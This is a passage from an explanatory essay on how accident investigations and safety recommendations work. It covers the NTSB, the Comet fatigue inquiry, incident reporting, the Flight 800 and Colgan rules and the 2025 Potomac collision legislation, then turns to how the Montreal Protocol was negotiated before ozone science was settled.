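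Divers recovered the two flight recorders about a week after the crash. One stores data such as speed and altitude, and the other stores cockpit sounds, which at that time covered the last 30 minutes of a flight. Hall noted that background noise, such as the engines, is sometimes more useful than what the pilots said. Physical evidence can be just as important. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, metallurgists used an electron microscope to trace the engine failure to a tiny flaw in a titanium disk.

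The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to its *The Party System*, so it invites organizations with the right expertise to join as "parties". In an airliner investigation, these usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the unions. The FAA takes part by law, and the NTSB chooses the other parties. The parties' specialists report to the NTSB, share what they know with one another and leave press statements to the NTSB.

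The weakness of this arrangement is that Boeing and TWA both had a great deal to lose from the findings. The board limits the problem by letting the parties take part only in collecting facts. At the end of this phase, each group's leader writes a factual report and asks the parties to check its accuracy. The reports then go into the docket, a public file. NTSB staff analyze the facts without the parties. The parties can submit their own proposed findings, but these also go into the docket, where their rivals can see them.

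The parties also have reason to correct each other, because a manufacturer would rather the cause was poor maintenance and an airline would rather it was poor design. But this doesn't help if they all benefit from overlooking the same thing. The board excludes insurers, lawyers and people representing claimants, so victims' families have no specialists in the investigation, while the companies they may later sue do. This arrangement is probably justified, since nobody knows a 747 as well as the company that built it, and the docket lets outsiders check the facts.

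The investigation ends with a public meeting at which staff present a proposed report and the board's members vote on it. Members can amend the report or publish a dissent. In August 2000 the board found that the probable cause of the Flight 800 crash was an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre tank. It could not be certain what ignited the vapour, but thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank. The 1974 Act requires the board to determine the "cause or probable cause or causes", so it can name more than one, and its reports often list contributing factors as well. This partly answers Cook's complaint that investigators invent a single cause to satisfy a need for blame, though headlines tend to include only the first sentence of the finding.

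The board then issues non-binding safety recommendations to whoever can fix the problem, and it can do so before the final report. By 1997, three years before the board voted on the cause of the Flight 800 crash, addressing explosive vapour in fuel tanks was on its list of most wanted safety improvements.

### Why courts cannot use the findings

A crash usually leads to lawsuits, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars the use of any part of a board report about an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages. The provision goes back at least to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958.

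Keeping the board's finding of probable cause from jurors denies them the best account of a crash, but it helps protect the investigation. Jurors would probably treat an official finding as the answer, so the investigation would in effect decide the case. Every party would then have a reason to send its lawyers, hold back awkward facts and fight over the report's wording. The board might also hesitate to name a cause that was likely but not proven. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010) gives a related reason for restricting testimony by the board's staff, which is to preserve the board's impartiality and keep litigants from obtaining the staff's opinions.

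The rule covers the board's determinations but not the underlying facts, so claimants can read the docket, hire their own experts and argue for the same conclusion in court. A company that helped investigate an accident can therefore still lose a lawsuit over it.

Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The board is not allowed to release the recording, and it publishes only the relevant parts of a transcript. A litigant can get the recording only if a judge first reviews it in private and decides that a fair trial is impossible without it. The judge must then restrict who can hear it and keep it under seal. Congress first added such limits in 1982 and rewrote them in 1990.

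One reason to restrict access to cockpit voice recordings is decency, since they may contain the last words of people whose families are still alive. Another is that few workers would accept a microphone that records them all day if their employer, the press or an opposing lawyer could listen afterwards. Pilots who expected this might speak less freely or resist the recorders, and investigators would lose some of their best evidence.

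### The Comet and the danger of guessing

Investigators also need enough time to find the cause. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952 with the British state airline BOAC. It flew much higher than propeller aircraft, so its cabin had to hold a greater pressure, which stretched the metal skin slightly on every flight.

On January 10, 1954, a BOAC Comet known as Yoke Peter broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. BOAC stopped flying its Comets the next day. A committee led by a BOAC engineer looked for the cause, with the manufacturer, de Havilland, among its members. Comets carried no flight recorders, and most of the wreckage was still on the seabed. The committee listed possible causes and decided that a fire was the most likely. De Havilland made dozens of modifications, including shields to protect the fuel tanks from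 broken engine blades. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the body that advised on airworthiness, wrote that nobody had established the real cause but that the changes covered every cause anyone had imagined.

Passenger flights resumed on March 23. On April 8, a second Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples and killed all 21 people on board.

The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness and asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state research centre at Farnborough, to find the cause. One theory was metal fatigue, in which repeated stress opens a crack that grows until the metal gives way. To test it, engineers enclosed the cabin of another Comet, Yoke Uncle, in a large tank and filled both with water. They repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure to its in-flight level, then let it out, while hydraulic jacks bent the wings. Each cycle took a few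 minutes and simulated a flight of several hours.

The engineers used water because it barely compresses. When the cabin failed, it split without exploding, and they could see where the crack had started. Compressed air would have blown the cabin apart and destroyed the evidence.

In June 1954 the cabin failed at the corner of a window after about 3,060 pressurized flights, of which about 1,230 were real and 1,830 simulated. Yoke Peter had broken up after 1,290 flights and Yoke Yoke after about 900. The numbers differ, but fatigue life varies a great deal even between aircraft of the same design. All three were still far below what de Havilland expected. A section of cabin in the company's own tests had lasted some 18,000 cycles.

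The Farnborough engineers traced the difference to an earlier test, in which De Havilland had put the same section under about twice the normal pressure to prove that it was strong enough. The test had stretched the metal slightly at the most stressed points. De Havilland had not realized that this made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins that carried passengers.

The tank test showed that a Comet could fail in this way, but not that Yoke Peter had. The proof came from the wreckage, which the Royal Navy had been recovering from the sea. That summer the navy brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at the corner of an opening for a radio aerial. Injuries to the victims' lungs also pointed to a sudden loss of pressure. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that fatigue of the cabin had destroyed Yoke Peter. He thought it had probably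 destroyed Yoke Yoke too, which had sunk too deep to recover.

The second inquiry may have succeeded for reasons other than its independence. The first committee included two companies that badly wanted the Comet back in the air, but it also had much less wreckage to study, and a misleading test by de Havilland gave it reason to think the cabin was sound. De Havilland also helped the Farnborough investigators. The case is better evidence for reproducing a failure before declaring it fixed, because the first committee had dozens of modifications made and none of them strengthened the part that broke.

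Investigators can still recommend a change before they know everything about an accident. The NTSB never proved what ignited the vapour on Flight 800, but investigators knew from the wreckage that the tank had exploded, and a tank without explosive vapour is safe from any spark. The board therefore knew of a link in the chain of causes that future explosions would share, whereas the Comet committee had only a list of possible causes.

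### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Investigations usually start after people have died, although others may already have survived the same mistake. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 on its way to Washington, diverted to Dulles airport because of strong winds. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was more than 40 miles away. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

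The cockpit recording showed that the crew noticed a higher minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on their chart, discussed it, and decided that the clearance allowed them to go lower. The controller thought the crew were responsible for keeping clear of the ground. The NTSB's members split three to two over the cause. The majority cited the crew's decision to descend but attributed it to unclear air traffic control procedures, which were the FAA's responsibility. They reached this finding in November 1975, seven months after the board had left the department that contained the FAA.

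The investigation also found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which had recently set up an internal reporting programme. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme that let pilots and controllers report dangerous incidents, and it promised not to punish most of those who did. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which could suspend the licence of a pilot who admitted to a violation such as flying at the wrong altitude. Many pilots did not trust its promise. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports instead, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976.

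NASA has no power over anyone's licence. Its staff may call the person who sent a report to ask for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person and send back the part of the form that has the name on it. The FAA and the airlines receive only the anonymous version, from which they can still learn about a confusing chart or procedure.

Limited immunity encourages people to report, in addition to the protection they get from anonymity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone who has committed another violation in the past five years. Without these limits, a reckless pilot could avoid punishment by filling in a form. The protection therefore goes mainly to people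 who made honest mistakes, whose reports are the most useful.

By 2001, analysts had studied more than 300,000 reports, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. That year, ICAO added voluntary reporting and a "non-punitive environment" to Annex 13. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* now also bars the NTSB from disclosing safety information that people volunteer outside an accident investigation if disclosure would discourage others from doing the same.

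These reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report, and those who want immunity have a particular reason to report their own mistakes. This weakens the commission's use of them as evidence that human performance causes more than two-thirds of aviation accidents and incidents. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that more pilots trust the system. The reports are more useful for discovering that a hazard exists. If a single report from the United crew had reached every airline that flew to Dulles, it could have warned the crew of Flight 514.

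## What becomes of accident investigators' recommendations

Accident investigations and anonymous reports prevent crashes only if somebody acts on them. Roosevelt complained in 1940 that the Air Safety Board could not make anyone act, and neither can the NTSB. By September 30, 2025, it had issued 15,682 safety recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). These cover ships, trains, roads and pipelines as well as aircraft.

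### From recommendation to rule

When the board sends a recommendation to the FAA, the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. Airlines and manufacturers are not legally required to reply to recommendations.

The board then grades the response. "Open—Acceptable Response" means the recipient is doing roughly what the board asked but has not finished. "Open—Unacceptable Response" means the board still hopes to change the recipient's mind. The board eventually closes the recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable. It accepts a different remedy if that solves the same problem. A bad grade has no legal force, but it is public, and the board lists refusals by federal transport agencies in its annual report to Congress.

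Even if the FAA agrees, a new rule can take years. The agency drafts it, estimates the costs and benefits, publishes it for comment and revises it. Since 1981 the White House budget office has also reviewed major rules to check that the benefits justify the costs. The NTSB can recommend what would prevent the next accident without having to weigh costs against benefits, so the two agencies may disagree even when both are doing their jobs well.

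The calculation is difficult for rare disasters. In 2008 the Department of Transportation valued each life saved at $5.8 million, so preventing one crash that killed 230 people was worth about $1.3 billion. But the analyst has to guess whether such a crash would otherwise happen once in ten years or once in fifty, and whether the rule passes may depend on that guess. Congress can skip the calculation by ordering the FAA to issue a rule.

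The NTSB has said for years that recipients eventually adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations. It issued 131 in 2025, 14 of them urgent, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Its office for railways, pipelines and hazardous materials issued 32 that year and closed 24 as acceptable, though many of those closed probably dated from earlier years.

An adoption rate of 80 percent is hard to interpret. The board grades the outcomes itself, and it counts every recommendation equally, whether it asks someone to circulate a warning or to modify thousands of aircraft, and whether it took twelve weeks or twelve years. The rate also leaves out changes that people make before the board formally asks for them. The board counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a ship fire at Port Newark killed two firefighters in 2023, the port authority stopped workers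 from using ordinary passenger vehicles to push broken-down cars onto ships.

### Twelve years to a rule on fuel tanks

The explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 led to one of the NTSB's slower successes. That December the board recommended that the FAA keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. Its long-term proposal was to fill the empty space in the tanks with nitrogen, which does not support combustion. Until then, airlines could keep the tanks cooler or carry more fuel in them.

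The FAA preferred to prevent sparks, and in 2001 it ordered manufacturers to re-examine their fuel systems for anything that could ignite the vapour. Advisory groups that included industry representatives had studied nitrogen systems in 1998 and 2001, and both times concluded that the cost was far too high for the lives the systems would save.

Removing the sparks would prevent fuel tank explosions only if engineers found every possible source, and investigators had not found the source on Flight 800. The centre tanks of two Boeing 737s also exploded on the ground, at Manila in 1990 and at Bangkok in 2001.

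The deadlock ended because the remedy became cheaper. Engineers had assumed they needed to reduce the oxygen in a tank to about 9 percent, but FAA tests showed that about 12 percent was low enough for an airliner. A fairly small device could do this by passing air from the engines through bundles of hollow fibres, which let oxygen escape and leave mostly nitrogen. The FAA announced in 2004 that it would propose a rule, published the proposal in 2005 and issued the final version in July 2008. It estimated the cost at roughly $100,000 to $300,000 per aircraft. Airlines had until about the end of 2017 to modify existing jets, 21 years after the crash.

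The FAA was right that the early designs were expensive, and its own research solved that problem. But in the meantime, passengers flew above explosive vapour. Few people seem to have died because of the delay, though nobody could have predicted that in 1996. Fuel-tank explosions were so rare that it is hard to show that the rule has saved any lives.

### How much safer flying has become

The case for the whole system is much stronger than the case for most single rules. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has measured airline safety for decades by comparing the number of passengers killed with the number of boardings. He prefers this to deaths per mile because most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one. In 2024 he and Jan Reig Torra published worldwide estimates that extended his earlier work:

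| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, dropping by nearly half or more from each decade to the next. The last period covers only five years, and its figure excludes people who caught COVID-19 on board.

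Airline deaths vary greatly from year to year. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, counted one fatal accident with 72 deaths in 2023, then seven with 244 deaths on board in 2024. In 2025 the collision near Washington and the crash of an Air India jet at Ahmedabad killed 305 people aboard the two airliners. But airlines now carry nearly 5 billion passengers a year, so the 2024 total amounts to only about one death per 20 million boardings.

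Investigators cannot take credit for all of this. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced. Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to attempt in flight. The engineer Don Bateman developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and later versions compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain.

But investigations often influenced when such inventions became compulsory. The FAA required ground-proximity warnings in December 1974, the same month that TWA Flight 514 hit the mountain near Dulles. In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, and the next year Congress ordered airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The system had been in development for years before the crash. Even when an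 investigation identifies where a chain of events could be interrupted, someone needs a practical way to do it.

Sharing data has made the airline industry less reliant on crashes to identify safety problems. In the late 1990s US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied accident reports and later routine flight data, then agreed on remedies. The FAA credits the team with helping to reduce the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83 percent in the decade to 2008. However, the FAA was itself a participant, and many other things improved in the same decade.

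Nobody can calculate how much of the improvement in air safety is due to accident investigation, because no country flew the same jets for fifty years without it. Differences between countries offer some evidence. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated that passengers in the most dangerous group of countries faced more than 30 times the risk of those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups can buy the same aircraft and read the same accident reports, so the gap probably has more to do with training, maintenance and regulators who can enforce the rules, without which a published finding is of little use.

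### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

Sometimes the response to an accident is fast but isn't based on what investigators found. On February 12, 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The crew had let the aircraft become too slow. A device rattled the control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain instead pulled the column back and kept pulling when a second device pushed it forward.

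The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause. It also cited the crew's failure to watch their speed, their conversation about unrelated matters, the captain's management of the flight, and Colgan's procedures for approaches in icy weather. The captain had failed several flight tests during his career and had not told Colgan about all of them. Colgan had not given its pilots experience of the second device in a simulator.

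The victims' families lobbied Congress, which passed an airline safety law in August 2010. The best-known provision requires every airline pilot to hold a certificate that normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Previously a first officer, the second pilot in the cockpit, could start with about 250. The new minimum would not have kept either pilot of Flight 3407 out of the cockpit, because the captain had about 3,400 hours and the first officer about 2,200.

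Defenders of the rule, including the families and the largest pilots' union, reply that Congress need not wait for a weakness to cause a crash before addressing it. The accident drew attention to how regional airlines hired and trained pilots, and defenders think more experience improves a pilot's judgement in ways that no test can measure. They also point out that accidents on US passenger airlines killed only two passengers between the Colgan crash and January 2025.

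This is a reasonable argument for having some minimum, but the evidence for 1,500 hours is weak. Many new pilots build their hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft, which gives them little practice at recovering a turboprop from a stall. European airlines hire first officers with around 200 hours after intensive training, and their safety record is also very good. The FAA allowed lower minimums in 2013, such as 750 hours for military pilots and 1,000 for graduates of approved aviation degrees. The rule also makes it slower and more expensive to become an airline pilot, which regional airlines blame for cuts in service to small cities.

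The minimum is also hard to credit for the good record because other parts of the same law followed the investigation's findings much more closely. Congress ordered better training in recognizing and recovering from stalls, and the FAA issued the rule in 2013, with most of the new training due by 2019. It also ordered a database through which airlines could see an applicant's past failures, though the FAA did not complete that rule until 2021.

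The law also led to new limits on pilots' working hours. The NTSB had found that fatigue probably impaired both pilots, but its members disagreed about whether to list fatigue as a contributing factor. The findings gave the limits some support but gave none to the 1,500-hour rule. That rule was easy to explain, however, and took effect in 2013, years before the database that could have shown Colgan the captain's full record.

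### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita was about to land at Reagan National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. A year later the NTSB published 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

The FAA had put a helicopter route so close to the approach to one runway that a helicopter and a landing jet could pass within about 75 feet of each other vertically. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* lists the placement of the route as part of the probable cause. Overworked controllers had also lost track of the situation, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of errors in their instruments. The FAA had plenty of warning, since its data showed more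 than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came uncomfortably close near the airport.

The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the route in March 2025, ten months before it finished the investigation, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The FAA has also forbidden controllers to rely only on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, according to Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026).

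But closing one route does not make other airports safer. Future collisions are more likely to share another cause, pilots not knowing where the other aircraft is. Since 2020, aircraft in most controlled airspace have had to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position every second, but not ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB has recommended compulsory receivers since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), and it repeated the advice after a midair collision in Alaska in 2019.

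In an NTSB (2026) simulation, a receiver with audible alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again 35 seconds before it. The collision-avoidance system already on board does not issue instructions to climb or descend when the plane is close to the ground. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chairwoman, told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried a receiver. The simulation is strong evidence that the crew would have had time to react, but it cannot show what they would have done.

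The cost seems modest. Homendy said that a portable receiver for a small aircraft can cost as little as $400 and that American Airlines had been fitting its larger jets for about $50,000 each, well below the FAA's estimate for the fuel-tank systems.

Most of the dispute was about the military. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, partly because of a fault in its equipment, but the crew also had permission not to broadcast. A 2018 agreement with the FAA, which Congress then wrote into law, lets some military aircraft fly without broadcasting because anyone with a tracking app can follow the signal. Ground stations can relay the radar position of these aircraft, but radar updates less often than a broadcast.

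In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act. It would require aircraft to carry receivers wherever they must already broadcast, by the end of 2031, and would limit the military's exemption to sensitive missions. The Pentagon supported the bill at first. But days before the House voted, it warned of unresolved costs and security risks, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

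On February 24, 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 for the ROTOR Act. The bill failed by one vote because House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Sam Graves, the Republican chair of the House transportation committee, objected that the bill dealt with only one of the board's main recommendations and tied aviation to a single technology, according to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*.

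Graves and other committee leaders had written their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they described as a response to all 50 recommendations. Two days after the vote, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) told them that the board "cannot support the ALERT Act in its current form". The board thought the bill would carry out only a few of the recommendations, and the bill did not require the receivers.

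The committees then revised the bill with technical help from the board. In late March the NTSB welcomed the new text in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), saying that the bill would require actions that "when completed, would address our recommendations." The board changed its position because the bill had changed. It still supported compulsory receivers, and it thanked the senators behind the ROTOR Act in the same statement.

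The House passed the revised ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10. The victims' families still opposed it, arguing that it relied on technology not ready for sale, so companies would ask for waivers and Congress would come under pressure to delay. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who led work on the ROTOR Act, thought the bill left the military's loopholes open. The bill gave the FAA more freedom to set the standards and exempted fighters, bombers, drones and some other military aircraft.

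In October 2026 the Army released its own investigation. The lead investigator recommended that Army crews carry receivers over dense urban areas and broadcast their position near the busiest airports, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The recommendation was less than the Senate wanted, but it weakened the argument that broadcasting was too great a security risk.

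On November 17, negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require receivers in civilian aircraft, but they had not settled the rules for the military. By early December there was still no final bill, and the Army had postponed resuming training flights near the airport, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends, lawmakers will have to start again in 2027.

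A requirement for civilian aircraft alone would be a large improvement. But one of the two aircraft in this collision was a military helicopter, and a broad military exemption would leave airliner crews with poorer information about such helicopters.

### Pressure on the investigators

While Congress argued over the board's recommendations, the board's members lost much of their legal protection from dismissal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President could dismiss a Federal Trade Commission member without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On October 31 a federal judge applied the ruling to Alvin Brown, the NTSB vice chairman whom President Trump had dismissed in May 2025. The judge held that the board's members exercise executive power, so Congress could not protect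 them from removal (*Brown v. Trump*, case summary by Krumins, Price and Abufarha, 2025, since updated).

The White House had dismissed a second member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. Inman, a Republican, had been the board's spokesman at the scene of the Washington collision. The White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings. He denied the accusations and called the dismissal "a political hit job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026).

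Inman had signed the letter against the ALERT Act eight days before he lost his job, but the other three members who signed it kept theirs, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter led to his dismissal. No public evidence shows that either dismissal changed a finding, and the board's report on the collision severely criticized both the FAA and the Army. But future members may worry that the President will dismiss them for a report he dislikes, a worry the 1974 Act was supposed to remove.

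The board's staff also fell, from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 in September 2025, after retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze. Ryan's *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (August 2026) reported that another departure would leave three of the board's five seats filled unless a new member arrived by October 2.

On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed without its wheels down at Muan airport in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit a concrete-reinforced embankment that held navigation equipment. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. The investigating board belonged to the transport ministry, which was also responsible for the airport and its embankment. The board's chairman, a former ministry official, stepped down from the investigation within weeks.

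In July 2025 investigators planned to announce that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine after a bird strike. The victims' families stopped the announcement because they thought it blamed the dead pilots and ignored the embankment. The investigators may have been right about the engine, but the families had little reason to trust them. Lawmakers have since moved the board from the ministry to the prime minister's office.

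## How governments agreed to control ozone-depleting chemicals before the science was settled

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they had much less evidence than investigators of poisoned capsules or crashed aircraft, who start with physical proof of harm that has already happened. No one could identify a person harmed by ozone depletion, and the case against CFCs was still mostly a chemical theory. Ozone was disappearing over Antarctica every spring, but scientists did not yet agree why.

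### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres above the ground. There it absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and causes skin cancer.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Industry adopted them in the 1930s to replace refrigerants that could burn, corrode metal or poison people. The American chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon and later found they also worked well in spray cans. By 1968 annual sales of spray cans with CFCs had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

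CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, but this is also why they reach the stratosphere. Most gases that people release break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out with the rain. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, and the ultraviolet light that could split them doesn't reach the lower atmosphere, because the oxygen and ozone above absorb it. They therefore drift around for decades, and some of them rise high enough to meet that light. It knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule, and two reactions follow:

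Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom removes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom (O), forming O₂ and releasing the chlorine, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. According to a Columbia University lecture slide, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. The cycle stops when the chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms a more stable compound. That compound may release the chlorine again or sink into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it.

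Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone at the University of Michigan had worked out in 1973 that chlorine could destroy ozone in this way. They were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets, and scientists thought very little free chlorine existed at that height. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a much larger source of chlorine. They calculated that the two most common CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If industry kept making them at the same rate, their concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times the existing level.

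Molina and Rowland also warned that any damage to the ozone layer would get worse for some time after people noticed it, even if production of CFCs stopped, because CFCs take years to rise to the stratosphere. They had not measured any loss of ozone, and they pointed out that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on the surface of particles. Those reactions later turned out to be crucial to ozone loss in Antarctica.

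### From spray cans to Montreal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory |
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC spray cans |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| September 1986 | A US industry alliance accepts international controls |
| November 1986 | The US government adopts its negotiating goals |
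| December 1986 | Formal talks on a protocol begin |
| June 1987 | President Reagan settles a cabinet dispute over the goals |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | An international panel blames CFCs for the hole |
| October 1988 | Governments agree to set up a technical panel on substitutes |

News coverage of the theory led millions of Americans to stop buying CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, as Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the Protocol, recalled in a 2001 address. The US government then banned most of these sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. CFCs were easy to replace in sprays, because a deodorant can use another propellant or a pump. But their other uses, such as refrigeration, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic circuits, kept growing, and by the mid-1980s this growth had reversed the decline in production.

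International talks stalled in the early 1980s, with each side proposing a rule that would require little change at home. Countries that had already restricted CFC sprays proposed that everyone do so. The European Community, forerunner of the European Union, proposed a limit on the capacity to make CFCs, which its producers could easily accept because they had capacity to spare. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts. Governments also asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to continue work on a protocol, which they hoped to adopt in 1987.

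Two months later, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. By 1984 the ozone layer above the researchers' station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Jonathan Shanklin, who had noticed the decline in the records, at first thought it was a local curiosity.

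The Vienna Convention was signed two months before the discovery of the ozone hole, and the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had known about the hole for more than two years. Some later accounts get this sequence wrong. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, puts the signing of the Protocol two months before the discovery.

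The cause of the Antarctic ozone loss was still uncertain. Farman and colleagues suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine, but they did not prove it. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, soon proposed a more detailed chemical explanation, in which stable chlorine compounds react on the icy particles of polar clouds, releasing chlorine in a form that attacks ozone when the sun returns in spring. Other scientists thought that changed winds were bringing in air with little ozone, or that solar activity had created nitrogen compounds that destroyed it.

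The evidence from the rest of the world was weaker still. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease.

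### The bargain of 1987

Formal talks began in December 1986. By April 1987 the chairman had drafted a compromise that would freeze the use of CFCs, then cut it by 20 percent, then perhaps by another 30. He proposed two options for the last step, which would happen either only if a majority of the member countries voted for it or automatically unless two-thirds voted against it. If governments could not agree later, the first option would leave the cut at 20 percent, while the second would bring it to 50.

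The negotiators also had to decide what to measure. Robert Reinstein, a US trade official who negotiated the article on controls, described the dispute in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40 percent of what they made, so as the limit tightened they could supply their own industries by exporting less, and their customers abroad would run short. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

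Reinstein and a friend on the European side worked out over dinner and beer that the treaty could limit both. Their instructions did not allow them to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. Each then acted as if the idea were new and promised to take it home. Reinstein says he still had to overcome objections from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) during the final week in Montreal.

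On September 16, 1987, governments agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it in two cuts by the end of the 1990s. The second cut would take effect automatically unless they voted to stop it.

### The proof arrives

While the diplomats were finishing the text, scientists were flying a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane into the ozone hole. About two weeks after the signing, they reported high levels of reactive chlorine and the largest seasonal loss of ozone yet. Ozone dropped sharply where the planes met a steep rise in chlorine monoxide, the product of the first reaction above. Levels of nitrogen compounds were low, which counted against the theory that solar activity was responsible.

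In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published its review of all the measurements. It concluded that CFCs and halons, related bromine-containing chemicals common in fire extinguishers, had caused the Antarctic losses. It also found that ozone had declined slightly but significantly over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. The models that informed the treaty had not predicted the Antarctic losses or the northern decline.

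Governments signed the 1987 treaty as a precaution and decided to eliminate CFCs later, in response to established damage. In the first attempt to repair the Comet, a committee had likewise acted early, approving dozens of modifications without knowing why the aircraft had broken up. The committee's mistake put passengers back into a dangerous aircraft, whereas if the theory about CFCs had been wrong, companies would have spent money on substitutes they did not need, and governments could have voted to stop the cuts. Governments also had a specific mechanism to act on, which chemists had studied for thirteen years.

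### Whether the ozone hole made the difference

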